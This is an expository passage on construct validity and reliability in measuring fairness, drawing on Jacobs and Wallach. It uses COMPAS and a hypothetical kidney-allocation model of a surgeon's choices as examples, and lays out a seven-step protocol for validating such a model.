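A hospital can run all these checks and still be measuring the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use ideas from the social sciences to distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS, the program from the bail study, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but a person can commit a crime without being arrested or be arrested without having committed one.

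Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that it has received little attention in AI evaluation. A kidney model might be meant to capture what the surgeon would choose if informed and rested, what the public values, or who ought to get the kidney. The same 400 answers might measure the first fairly well, the second badly and the third not at all.

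*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. The table applies five of them to a model of one surgeon's considered choices.

| Kind of validity | What to ask | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the model cover everything relevant? | She cares whether someone else could look after the children, but the model only counts them |
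| Convergent | Do other ways of measuring her values agree? | Her weights change greatly when she may toss a coin |
| Discriminant | Is the model picking up something else? | Its scores depend on which patient appeared on the left |
| Predictive | Does it predict related behaviour? | It matches her survey answers but not her votes on a hospital committee |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what is already known? | It makes her favour heavy drinkers, although everything else suggests she doesn't |

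Response instability is a problem of reliability, or whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. Repeating a question can help with random slips, but not with errors that always go in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. If a ruler gives slightly different readings, their average will approach the true height. But men on dating websites exaggerate their height more than women do, and averaging thousands of profiles won't remove that difference. Similarly, asking a surgeon a question ten times won't remove a prejudice that affects all ten answers.

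Jacobs and Wallach also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about values. Suppose one researcher estimates a weight of 0.50 per dependent and another estimates 0.30. If both are trying to predict the same surgeon's decisions, more data could settle the matter. If they disagree about whether a fair system should reward people for raising children, more data about the surgeon won't help. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly, because those most affected find it hard to take part when the values are hidden in mathematics.

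### A protocol for one kidney model

Suppose a hospital wants to advise a surgeon at night using a model of her own considered choices. The researchers should first write down that purpose and the results that would make them reject or change the model. Otherwise they could explain away any bad result. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | What the researchers do | What would count against the model |
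|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the ceiling | Ask 400 random comparisons when she is rested, allow coin tosses, and repeat 100 of them on another day | Her repeated answers agree 90% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 90% and 95%, but the model predicts fewer than 80% of the answers kept back |
| 2. Simulate | Fit the model to artificial surgeons with known rules who are as inconsistent as she is | It misses a real cut-off or reports one that isn't there |
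| 3. Test a rival | Ask a dozen questions on which the model and its closest rival strongly disagree | Her answers follow the rival |
| 4. Discuss the changes | Show her the answers she changed and ask which she stands by, and why | She stands by answers that the model treats as noise, or relies on a feature it lacks |
| 5. Ask for endorsement | Show her the model and an unlabelled decoy, with the patients each would have chosen last year | She accepts the decoy just as readily, or rejects the model when she sees its results |
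| 6. Vary the weights | Rank last year's patients again with other weights that fit her answers almost as well | The patient at the top often changes, but the model still reports a clear winner |
| 7. Invite objections | Put the rule to patients, donors, and surgeons who disagree with her | They raise an objection that nobody at the hospital can answer |

In step 1, the researchers should also fit a plain weighted sum. If it predicts her answers equally well, they would need steps 2 and 3 to support a more complicated account of how she decides.

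Some bad results can be repaired. If step 4 reveals a missing feature, the researchers can add it and start again with new questions, since the old ones have already influenced the model. If step 6 shows that many rankings depend on small changes in the weights, the model can report those cases as undecided and leave them to the surgeon. But if an objection in step 7 goes unanswered, the hospital could not give patient A a good reason for using the model, even if it describes the surgeon's choices perfectly.
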